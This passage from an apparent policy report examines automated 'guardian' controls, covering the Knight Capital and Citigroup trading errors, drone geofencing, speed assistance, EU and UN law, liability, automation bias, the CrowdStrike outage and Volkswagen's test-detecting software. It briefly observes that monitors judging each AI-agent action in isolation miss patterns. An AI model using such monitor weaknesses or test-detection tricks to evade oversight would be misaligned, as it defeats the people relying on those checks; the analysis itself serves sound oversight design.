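Knight also had a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no program stopped the router when the account exceeded it. The main monitoring tool depended on a person watching the screen. It raised no alarms and did not display the limits, and on busy days its figures were late and inaccurate. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. An automatic block at that level might have interrupted legitimate business, because the account held positions from several sources, but even a block at $100 million would have stopped the router in under a minute.

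Staff had a chance to intervene earlier. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails identifying the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, nobody had instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. Technicians tried to fix it while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too.

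Before the rule took effect, Knight assessed its controls and concluded that they complied. Its staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2013), the case was its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Citigroup, May 2022

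The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm who meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million on the morning of 2 May 2022. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. A price feed was unavailable, and one box on the screen used a default price of −1. It displayed a value of −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected.

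Citigroup's system used hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and soft blocks, which were warnings that a trader could dismiss. The table shows what the main controls did.

| Control | Setting that day | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each order in the basket | $2 billion or 200 million shares | Hard block | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Limit on the whole basket | None in London, $4 billion in New York | Missing | Would have stopped everything, according to the FCA |
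| Warning about the whole basket | $100 million | Soft block | Could not show the basket's value; trader dismissed it |
| Warnings about each order | $50 million or 30% of average daily trading | Soft block | Trader dismissed them |
| Suspension after a price move | 15% | Automatic, but staff could resume trading | Suspended 8 orders worth $2.4 billion |
| Alerts about large incoming orders | $25 million | Advisory | Produced 284 alerts, which the monitoring desk did not escalate |

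The soft blocks failed largely because of their design. The system put 711 messages in a single window that showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could dismiss every soft warning with one click, without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, adds that 65 of the messages were about hard blocks. The most useful warning, about the size of the whole basket, stated only that the value could not be found because market data was missing. A second window did show the remaining total of about $196 billion, but the trader clicked "OK".

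The orders then went to a program that spread the sales over the rest of the day, which gave other controls time to act. The trading system rejected seven orders, and four automatic controls suspended another 242, worth $163 billion, after execution had begun. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 9:07, eleven minutes after placing the order, and canceled the rest at 9:10. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

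The hard blocks worked as written and stopped 58 oversized orders, which made up more than half the basket by value. But they checked each order separately, so they let 291 others through, even though so many oversized orders in one basket were strong evidence that the whole basket was a mistake. A monitor for AI agents has the same problem if it judges each action without considering the ones before it.

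The FCA concludes that a hard limit on the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the bank had not extended it to London. Such a limit also needs a rule for missing data. The soft warning appeared without a value that morning, and a hard block would have failed too if it had been programmed to let a basket through when it could not find the value. The second window shows that the system could add up the individual orders, so a block based on that total should have worked.

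One limit was out of date. Citigroup originally suspended trading in a stock after a 5% price move, but raised the threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile. The change was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it for the next two years. A 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the sales.

Citigroup repaired these controls within two weeks. It returned the price limit to 5%, cut the hard limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million and added a $4 billion limit on baskets. The new basket limit would block a repeat of the $444 billion mistake, but it is still almost 70 times the size of the intended trade. A mistaken $3 billion basket, spread evenly over 349 stocks, would pass both size limits, with less than $9 million in each stock. Other controls might stop it, such as a new block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily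 trading.

An earlier incident shows that a block can also contribute to a loss. In May 2018, according to the PRA, a Citigroup desk had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders cancelled out. Both exceeded the exchange's limit of €20 million per order, and the exchange rejected them. Staff saw only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and resubmitted it, and Citigroup bought 2 million shares with no matching sale. The purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The exchange's limit worked as intended on each order, but neither it nor Citigroup's monitoring software could detect that the two orders were linked.

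The PRA had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. It also found that Citigroup tested its systems one by one and never followed an order through all of them, a test that could have revealed the gaps between controls. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million.

### Supervisory findings in 2025 and 2026

These two firms could be unusual. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Many ran the checks on an internal server that blocked any order breaching a limit before it left, and Knight had no check at that point.

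The weaknesses were mostly in how people managed the controls. Some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff understood them poorly. Firms that bought algorithms from outside suppliers did not always know how the suppliers had developed them. The FCA asked two of the ten firms for attestations, which are formal commitments to make improvements, according to its reply to a freedom-of-information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The review relied on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, data requests and meetings. These are reasonable evidence that the controls exist, but weaker evidence that they would stop an unanticipated error, since Knight's own assessment had also found its controls satisfactory.

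The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators reviewed pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports the review's July 2025 findings that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that their practices often differed and were not always robust.

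ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) followed in February with guidance for supervisors. It recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm after any change to its thresholds, alert triggers or kill switch. This would cover a change like Citigroup's increase in its price limit to 15%. The briefing also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested one. According to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the guidance treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks. Unlike RTS 6, the briefing is not binding.

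### Drone geofencing

EU drone rules rely on warnings. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945 requires several classes of drone to have a geo-awareness function, which holds a map of restricted zones defined by national authorities and alerts the pilot to a possible breach. The drone must also warn the pilot when its positioning is too poor for the function to work properly. The same duty would suit any guardian algorithm that depends on sensors. Manufacturers may add a function that keeps the drone out of a zone, but the regulation does not require one.

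DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, had voluntarily gone further. Its drones would not take off in or enter certain zones, such as those around major airports, unless the pilot got DJI to unlock them. In January 2025, DJI replaced these locks in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss, and began using the zones published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It had already made a similar change in several European countries.

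DJI argued that the law makes the pilot responsible for a flight and that the FAA does not require manufacturers to block one. It also pointed out that US authorities now have Remote ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity and location, to help them enforce the rules. There is a good case for leaving responsibility with pilots and enforcement with the authorities. DJI, a private company, had been deciding who could fly where, and even a pilot with official permission needed it to lift the lock.

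Brendan Schulman, a former head of policy at DJI, objected that the change could greatly affect safety, especially among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Remote ID does not answer this objection, because it helps the authorities find a pilot after a breach and may deter someone who knows the rules, but cannot stop a beginner who dismisses a warning near a runway. DJI announced the change within days of a drone hitting a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles. The collision shows how serious a breach can be, but it happened while the locks were still in place, so it is not evidence about the effect of removing them.

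The choice can differ by zone. A lock makes most sense at the end of a runway, where a collision could kill many people and few drone pilots have a reason to fly. Around a large park with occasional restrictions, a lock would stop many more lawful flights for each dangerous one it prevented.

### Intelligent speed assistance

A car's speed limit is much more clearly defined than an "appropriate" order size. The EU has required speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024 under Regulation (EU) 2019/2144. The system finds the limit from road signs, map data or both. If the car exceeds it, the system responds with a sound, a vibration, resistance in the accelerator pedal or an automatic reduction in power, depending on which the manufacturer chose. The driver can override any of these by pressing the accelerator harder, or switch the system off until the car next starts.

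Under the regulation, the system must let drivers exceed the speed it recommends. One reason for caution is that the car may have the wrong limit. A camera can miss a sign behind a lorry or read one meant for a slip road, and a map may not include new roadworks. The car may also misapply a limit that covers only heavy vehicles or certain hours. The regulation calls for performance targets that keep such errors to a minimum in real driving, but it allows for some to remain.

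If a system had the right speed limit for 95% of the distance, someone who drove 12,000 kilometres a year would still cover 600 kilometres with the wrong one. The system would miss real speeding where its limit was too high and give false alarms where it was too low. If the system only warns, false alarms annoy drivers and may tempt them to switch it off. A system that enforced every limit could slow a car from 120 to 50 km/h on a motorway because it had read the sign on the exit, and the driver behind would have no warning.

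### Who sets the limit and who can override it

The three regimes divide authority in different ways.

| | Trading | Drones | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | The firm for price, size and capital; the law for other requirements, such as trading bans | Aviation and other public authorities | Road authorities |
| What the law requires | Reject the order | Warn the pilot (EU) | Alert the driver or resist the accelerator |
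| Who can override it | In the EU, a designated person after a check by risk managers | The pilot | The driver |
| What happens after a false block | The firm can resubmit the order, perhaps at a worse price | The flight is delayed or interrupted | The car may slow dangerously |

Public authorities set speed limits and airspace restrictions, but the systems that EU law requires in cars and drones let the driver or pilot break them. Trading rules require firms to block orders that exceed price or size limits, but the firms choose those limits. The US trading rule also makes brokers block orders that would break legal requirements. This part of the rule is the closest match to a guardian that enforces regulation, because the law both sets the limit and requires the block. DJI's old locks blocked drone flights, but the company chose to impose them and could remove them.

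Trading rules can require firms to block an order partly because they can usually hold it back safely, whereas a car or drone is already moving. Custom also matters, because brokers have long worked under rules that restrict what their staff may do. Drivers are used to deciding for themselves whether to obey a speed limit, and the EU chose to preserve that freedom.

A trading firm that sets its own limits bears much of the loss from its errors, but it may overlook the effect on other investors who trade at the distorted prices. In 37 of the stocks affected by Knight's error, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

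### Stopping errors and reducing harm

There is good evidence that hard limits stop particular errors. At Citigroup, 58 orders exceeded a limit, and none reached the market. They were worth $248 billion, but the harm prevented was much smaller. Of the $189 billion in orders that did reach the trading system, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion, or less than 1%, before the trader cancelled the rest. At the same rate, the blocked orders would have added about $1.8 billion of sales, so the blocks probably cut the total by more than half.

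It is much harder to show that the rules have made markets safer overall. Enforcement cases cover only failures, because regulators have no reason to publish a case about a mistake that a limit caught. They also rarely count the lawful orders that the limits block. The 2025 and 2026 reviews assess whether firms have suitable controls, not how often erroneous trades occur. Regulators could learn more by requiring firms to report every hard block, whether the order was a mistake and what happened to it afterwards. Citigroup's records might already contain a useful comparison, since its New York desk had a basket limit for nine years while its London desk had none.

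Drones and cars present a different problem, because other changes happened at the same time. DJI removed its US locks after Remote ID came into use, so any change in airspace breaches could be due to either. The EU introduced speed assistance together with other safety equipment, including automatic emergency braking, so a fall in deaths among people in new cars would not show which device was responsible. Researchers could learn more by comparing cars that sound a warning with otherwise similar cars whose accelerator pedal pushes back, and recording how often drivers of each switch the system off.

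## Who can require, certify and switch off a guardian

Controlling a guardian involves four powers: requiring an operator to install one, setting the limits it applies, approving it for use, and overriding it. Different people can hold these powers. For example, US federal law requires a stockbroker to have controls that check its orders, but the broker chooses most of the limits and its chief executive certifies the controls.

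Each party with power over a guardian can weaken it in a different way. A legislature can require a guardian but let a firm set the limits too high. A tester can approve one that works in the laboratory but not in traffic, and a driver can switch off one that works well.

### What EU and UN law requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as programs that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their life. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system while it runs, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance in use to check whether it still complies.

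The organisation that uses the system also has duties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by Reed and colleagues, lists five under Article 26: follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, ensure good input data, monitor the system and keep its logs, and suspend it if risks emerge. They treat suspension as an absolute duty but most of the others as duties of care. The organisation must have a monitoring system but does not have to guarantee that it will prevent harm.

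A bank could meet these requirements without a guardian by giving a trained employee a screen and a stop button, and keeping logs that no program checks in real time. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because an amending law has postponed them to December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Several 2026 papers still give the date as August 2026.

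The EU Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from January 2027. It requires autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless forklifts, to have a "supervisory function" where relevant. This function alerts a remote human supervisor to dangerous situations and lets that person stop the machine, restart it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate while the function is inactive.

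The regulation also requires a machine that learns to stay within its defined task and movement space. A guardian could enforce that limit, but the manufacturer may build the limit into the main controller instead. If a safety component uses machine learning and its behaviour can change, an outside body must assess it before sale. This requirement would cover a guardian that learns but not one with fixed rules, so manufacturers have a reason to keep their guardians simple.

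UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Some of its limits are numerical. At 60 km/h, for instance, the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres, behind the vehicle ahead. The car must also obey national traffic rules, record when the system was driving, and stop if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. A newer, broader UN text on automated driving relies more on the manufacturer's safety case and on reports of how its cars perform in use.

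None of these laws requires a guardian in the full sense, meaning a separate program that intervenes by itself, though the trading rules come closer.

| Law | Who or what monitors | Who sets the limits | Who approves | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | People, with the help of logs | The Act in general terms, standards bodies in detail | Often the provider, sometimes an outside body | The people assigned to oversight |
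| Machinery Regulation | A remote human supervisor | The manufacturer, within general safety requirements | An outside body, for safety components that learn | The supervisor, who can stop the machine |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | The driving system itself | The regulation and national traffic law | A national approval authority | The driver |

Etzioni and Etzioni wanted the law to require guardians in at least one field, surveillance. They described a New York police system that combined data from cameras and number-plate readers and kept it for five years or more. They proposed that the law require automatic erasure after a short period, with exceptions such as the aftermath of a terrorist attack, and that guardians audit the surveillance programs to make sure the data is erased.

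### A duty to restrict AI agents

Reed and colleagues read data protection law as already requiring technical restrictions on AI agents, under the duty to build privacy into a system's design. For now, this requirement could cover only blocking an agent's actions, because methods for correcting the agent itself are, they admit, still a research topic.

The two enforcement actions cited in the paper give this reading of the law only weak support. One concerned Snap's assessment of its chatbot's privacy risks, and the other concerned notes that H&M managers kept about their staff. Neither regulator ordered the company to install anything like a guardian. The paper is more convincing when it argues that a machine's autonomy is no excuse. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, and the authority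 argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The data-protection regulator rejected that defence.

Firms may have a legal reason not to monitor. Reed and colleagues point out that thorough monitoring produces evidence that a firm knew of a problem and should have acted, whereas a firm that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. Evidence collected for a financial regulator could also expose the firm to a data-protection case. If guardians are voluntary, the most careful firms may therefore take on the greatest legal risk, a disadvantage that a general requirement would remove.

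The user also may not know enough to set the limits. A bank doesn't know the weaknesses of the model it uses, and the developer, who does, doesn't know how that bank will use it. Reed and colleagues therefore want regulation to apply to suppliers, either directly or through contracts that give customers and regulators access to information. Microsoft, a large supplier of AI services, funded the research, though this recommendation would add to its duties.

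### Waiting until compliance is cheap

A legislature that fears regulating too early can pass a rule now and have it take effect only once software can do most of the compliance work. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, call a clause that sets this condition an automatability trigger.

One proposed example is a law against exporting certain AI models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million to train and make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Testing for this ability now depends heavily on human experts, whom a small company may be unable to afford. The law would therefore take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that a suitable automated test existed. The test could wrongly exempt at most 1% of the models the law covers and wrongly include at most 1% of other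 models. It would have to cost no more than $10,000 per model, be available to every regulated firm on fair terms and produce a summary that people could review. These figures are only illustrative.

It would be hard to show that a test meets the 1% limits. To be 95% confident that a test wrongly exempts fewer than 1% of covered models, the Secretary would need to see it classify about 300 of them without a mistake. There may not be 300 such models, and experts would first have to identify them by the slow manual method that the test is meant to replace. Even a test that met both limits would raise many false alarms if covered models were rare, as any monitor does when breaches are rare.

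The clause leaves approval to a public official, so no firm certifies its own tool. But if the company with the best technology for building the test wants to avoid the law, it gains by not building the test. A company that hopes to sell the test has the opposite incentive, because approval would oblige other firms to comply with the law, giving the seller customers. Independent testing would guard against a seller's exaggerated claims but could not make a reluctant developer build the test. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that governments and others could help with public data sets, subsidised computing and advance commitments to buy.

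They also accept that a dangerous capability might arrive before the tool, in which case the law would take effect too late. A legislature could limit this risk by setting a date when the law would apply with or without the tool, but firms would then lose the guarantee of low costs. Triggers would also favour rules that machines can easily check. A cap on order size would take effect immediately, while a duty of reasonable care might never take effect, even if it addressed a more serious harm.

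In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) thinks compliance costs will soon be too low to be a serious objection to most regulation. Compliance staff spend much of their time interpreting rules, assessing risks, summarising documents and writing reports, and language models can do all of this cheaply. Ohm goes through the AI Act and concludes that software could at least partly automate every supposedly burdensome duty.

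Ohm's definition of compliance costs excludes changes that a law requires to a system's design or behaviour. For a guardian, these could be the largest costs, since they include extra sensors and lawful actions blocked by false alarms. Ohm acknowledges that software cannot replace a board's scrutiny or a public consultation. O'Keefe and Frazier expect the costs that remain after automation to be larger than Ohm does. For example, automation would not shorten a compulsory six-month wait before a company could release a model.

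### Regulators that firms choose and pay

Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. The government would set the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for automated cars, and each regulator would develop its own method of achieving it. A regulator might collect data from the cars, use machine learning to detect risky driving, and alter the manufacturer's algorithms where necessary. The government would audit the results and could suspend or revoke a regulator's licence.

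Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that private standards bodies lack the democratic authority to do so. A committee of engineers can decide how strong a boiler should be, but a standard for measuring discrimination involves contested choices about values. The same objection applies to the technical standards that will fill in the details of the AI Act, because a developer that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act.

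The danger is that a company will choose a lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak federal oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They want private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, while the licence holds the quality of regulation to the government's standard. Competitors would have a reason to expose cheating, and a government could supervise five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies. They concede that competition would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies developed a particular kind of AI.

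Licensing also works only if the government can measure the outcome. Suppose it allows one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and the cars under one private regulator drive 100 million miles a year. If those cars were twice as dangerous as permitted, they would still have about a 40% chance of no more than one fatal crash that year. The government might need several years of data to notice the problem. If a guardian is meant to prevent even rarer disasters, the government would have to test the guardian itself instead of waiting for the results. Hadfield, who was a senior policy adviser to OpenAI, and Clark, a founder of Anthropic, also had a stake in the proposal, since it would let such companies choose and pay their own regulators.

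California has adopted a much milder scheme. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026. A state agency, which has until January 2028 to set the criteria, will designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. These organisations may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Even so, an assessor that hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

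Hiring one of these organisations is voluntary under the framework, which takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors. An assessor could examine a guardian as one of a company's internal controls, but the law does not require the company to have a guardian.

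### Agents that obey the law themselves

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that, as an alternative to outside enforcement, developers design AI agents to refuse to take illegal actions, even on their users' orders. Such an agent might negotiate a contract for a manager but refuse to forge a signature on it. The proposal is especially relevant to governments, because an official who wants to break the law often needs help from subordinates, who can refuse. Replacing those subordinates with obedient agents would remove that obstacle.

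A law-following agent could respond to situations that no specification covers, as a conscientious employee does. But if one model both chooses an action and judges whether it is lawful, a single misunderstanding can corrupt both decisions. Somebody also has to decide which laws the agent must follow and test whether it does. An operator could rely on the agent's own judgement for vague duties and on a guardian for firm limits, such as a maximum payment.

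### Lock or override

An override can stop an autonomous system or let it proceed with an action its guardian has blocked. The stop button in the AI Act does the first, which is usually the cautious choice. A law can treat the two differently, letting almost anyone stop a system but restricting who may release a blocked action, as EU trading rules do for blocked orders.

Etzioni and Etzioni considered whether passengers should be able to override an automated car's program. A passenger may need to stop and help people trapped in a burning car, or exceed the speed limit in a medical emergency. But a drunk or angry passenger could misuse the power, and if cars coordinated their movements to avoid collisions, individual overrides could make everyone less safe. The Etzionis replied that free societies rarely prevent people from modifying their own tools, and usually punish misuse afterwards.

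Their compromise was to let passengers override the car at will but have a program assess each override. If a passenger then drove dangerously, the program would steer the car to the side of the road and stop it. They doubted that programs could do this in 2016 but expected that later ones would.

This compromise gives the guardian the final decision while the car is in use. The Etzionis accept this in a footnote, where they say that people can avoid the monitor only by leaving the car idle or not using it. The guardian would also have to distinguish a race to hospital from a joyride, and the two could produce identical sensor readings. An error could leave a dying passenger at the roadside. A simpler arrangement would let the passenger exceed the limit by a fixed margin, record that they did so, and leave a court to decide whether the emergency was real.

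### The Tempe crash

Developers can override safety systems too, and their decisions can affect every car they operate. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

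The NTSB found in 2019 that Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It recognised an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, then held back its response for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was concerned about false alarms. Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to take over, but she had been looking at her phone.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in showing that its brakes worked, but the result is plausible, since even late braking would have greatly reduced the impact speed.

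Uber disabled Volvo's system because of a real engineering problem with the radars and because two programs that both control the brakes can conflict. This removed an independent check and left a distracted human as the only backup. The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing among the factors that contributed to the crash. Uber later changed its cars so that Volvo's system could stay on. A law that requires a guardian should therefore also limit the developer's power to disable it, for instance by requiring outside approval and an equally reliable replacement during tests.

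The legal consequences fell mainly on the operator in the driver's seat. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment.

### When an approved guardian misses a breach

Suppose a regulator approves a guardian that catches 99% of breaches, and a delivery robot injures someone during a breach the guardian misses. O'Keefe and Frazier discuss how much protection the law might give a firm that properly uses an approved compliance tool. The law could presume that the firm complied but let others prove otherwise, or it could treat use of the tool as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would prevent the injured person from suing for negligence. Either way, O'Keefe and Frazier would deny protection to a firm that gave the tool misleading or incomplete information.

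Conclusive protection would leave the victim to bear the loss and give the operator little reason to fix a weakness it discovered after approval. A rebuttable presumption would let the victim use the guardian's log to show that the robot had nearly hit several people before. California offers still weaker protection. Under the law that GovBuddy reproduces, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm.

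In the EU, an injured person will often not have to prove negligence. The Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. The victim must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The developer of the guardian may be liable as the maker of a component, alongside the manufacturer of the robot. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help someone whose loan application a program had wrongly rejected.

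Under the directive, a company can use regulatory compliance as a defence only if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect. Official approval alone is not enough. A rule setting a minimum following distance would rarely qualify, because the manufacturer could have programmed a longer distance.

Courts will also need a standard for judging the guardian's mistake. Reed and colleagues suggest asking whether an AI system performed at least as well as a person would in the same situation. They note that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already uses careful and competent human drivers as its standard for approving self-driving cars. A guardian could prevent far more accidents than such a driver and still fail to detect a pedestrian whom any attentive person would have seen. A court could rightly hold the manufacturer liable for the resulting accident even if the regulator was right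 to approve the guardian on its overall record.

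## What can go wrong when automated enforcement is relied on

Once a guardian is approved, staff may check the operational system less carefully, and firms may design their products around whatever the guardian measures. A guardian can therefore do harm even when it works exactly as specified, and testing the guardian alone will not reveal that harm.

### People who stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for other evidence. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008), an article on US government systems that decide matters such as welfare benefits, warns that this bias also affects the officials who hear appeals. Officials who assume that the computer is right will uphold its mistakes at the hearing meant to correct them.

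Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured the effect in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to events shown on its gauges. Some also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes failed to announce an event. Participants without the aid responded to 97% of those events, while those with it responded to 59%. When the aid recommended something that reliable gauges contradicted, participants followed it about 65% of the time.

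These figures suggest how good a guardian must be before it improves on an unaided person. Suppose the guardian catches a share g of all breaches, staff act on every breach it reports, and they notice 59% of the rest. Together they catch:

g + 0.59(1 − g)

The guardian and the person together catch more than the 97% that the person catches alone only if the guardian's own catch rate, g, is above about 93%. If the guardian caught 90%, the total would be about 96%. The comparison is too generous to the unaided person, since nobody could check a million actions by hand. But it shows that a guardian adds less protection than its own catch rate suggests.

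Adding a second person may not help. In a later experiment (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews made these errors as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow a wrong recommendation, but they still missed events that the aid did not flag. Citron cites the experiment in support of training hearing officers, who have a computer's decision to question, but someone who relies on a guardian has nothing to question when it misses a breach.

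Doctors have shown the same weakness with a language model. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, and all could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others, so the training did not fully protect them from bad advice. The trial was small and had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better on their own.

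### Too many alerts

People can also learn to ignore a guardian's alerts. In a 2006 review of hospital studies, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct because the alert did not matter for that patient. But someone who dismisses alerts all day may dismiss an important one, as the Citigroup trader did.

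The obvious remedy is to send fewer alarms. The guardian raised 10,098 alarms in a million actions, and 99 of those alarms were true. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each alarm would need 42 eight-hour days to check them all. A second, independent check would cut the review time to under seven hours, and about half of the remaining alarms would be true. The second check would miss one breach that the first had caught, but a reviewer working through all 10,098 alarms would probably miss more than one.

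Each alert also needs to include evidence that a person can judge. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) quotes a journalist's account of a police officer in Modesto, California, who reviews every ticket from the city's red-light cameras. He receives about 40 cases each morning and spends a few hours on them. He gives drivers the benefit of the doubt and rejects about 20% of the tickets, for example because the photograph is too poor to identify the driver.

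This is one officer's description of his own work, so it is weak evidence that such reviews are accurate. A firm could test its reviewers by mixing cases with known answers into their alerts, much as airports project images of fake weapons onto baggage scanner screens. Citron would also require hearing officers to explain in detail which of the computer's findings they relied on, and cites research in which this reduced automation bias.

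### One guardian on every machine

If every firm used the same approved guardian, they would all be exposed to the same faults in it. A regulator might still prefer this, because a single guardian would apply the rules consistently and need only one assessment.

The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack and can block suspicious activity. Falcon resembles a guardian, although it protects against intruders rather than enforcing regulation. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a new file of detection rules. According to the company's analysis, one rule used 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20, and it crashed when it tried to read the missing input. Because Falcon ran in the core of Windows, it crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

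Tests had not revealed that the 21st input was missing, because earlier rules had accepted any value for it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled about 8.5 million computers. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many were in airlines, hospitals and banks, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program in stages, but it sent rule files to everyone at once. The developer of a guardian could easily make the same distinction, because a new speed limit or order cap would also arrive as data and might seem too small a change to need a gradual release. If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the computers that the file disabled, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped the release. It has since introduced staged releases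 for rule files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

Rolling out an update in stages is harder when a law changes on a fixed date, because a guardian that receives the update late will enforce the old limit. Regulators could publish machine-readable limits several weeks before they take effect. Developers could then try the new limits on a few systems while the old ones still applied to the rest.

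Using several different guardians would also limit the damage when one fails. Suppose 100 fleets of delivery vans each have a guardian that fails on one day in 1,000. If all the fleets share one guardian, they all stop together about once every three years. If their guardians fail independently, one of the fleets stops about every ten days. The average number of lost days is the same, but a city can cope much more easily with losing one fleet than losing all 100.

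However, it is hard to write programs that fail independently. In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson had programmers at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran each on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but several versions failed on the same case far more often than chance would explain. Programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. Guardians from different suppliers would probably share some faults, especially if the regulator gave every supplier the same faulty specification.

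Guardians may also differ in what they treat as legal, as the 52 programmers' programs for enforcing speed limits did. A regulator could reduce these differences by publishing one set of test cases that every guardian must pass, while leaving suppliers to write their own code.

Somebody must also decide in advance what an operational system does when its guardian fails. A trading firm can stop sending orders, but thousands of cars stopping at once would block the roads, and if they kept driving, they would do so without a guardian. A car could instead slow down and leave the road at the next safe place, if this fallback does not depend on the failed guardian.

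### Meeting the limit and missing its purpose

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The limit was meant to protect the air people breathe, but the official test measured emissions only in a laboratory.

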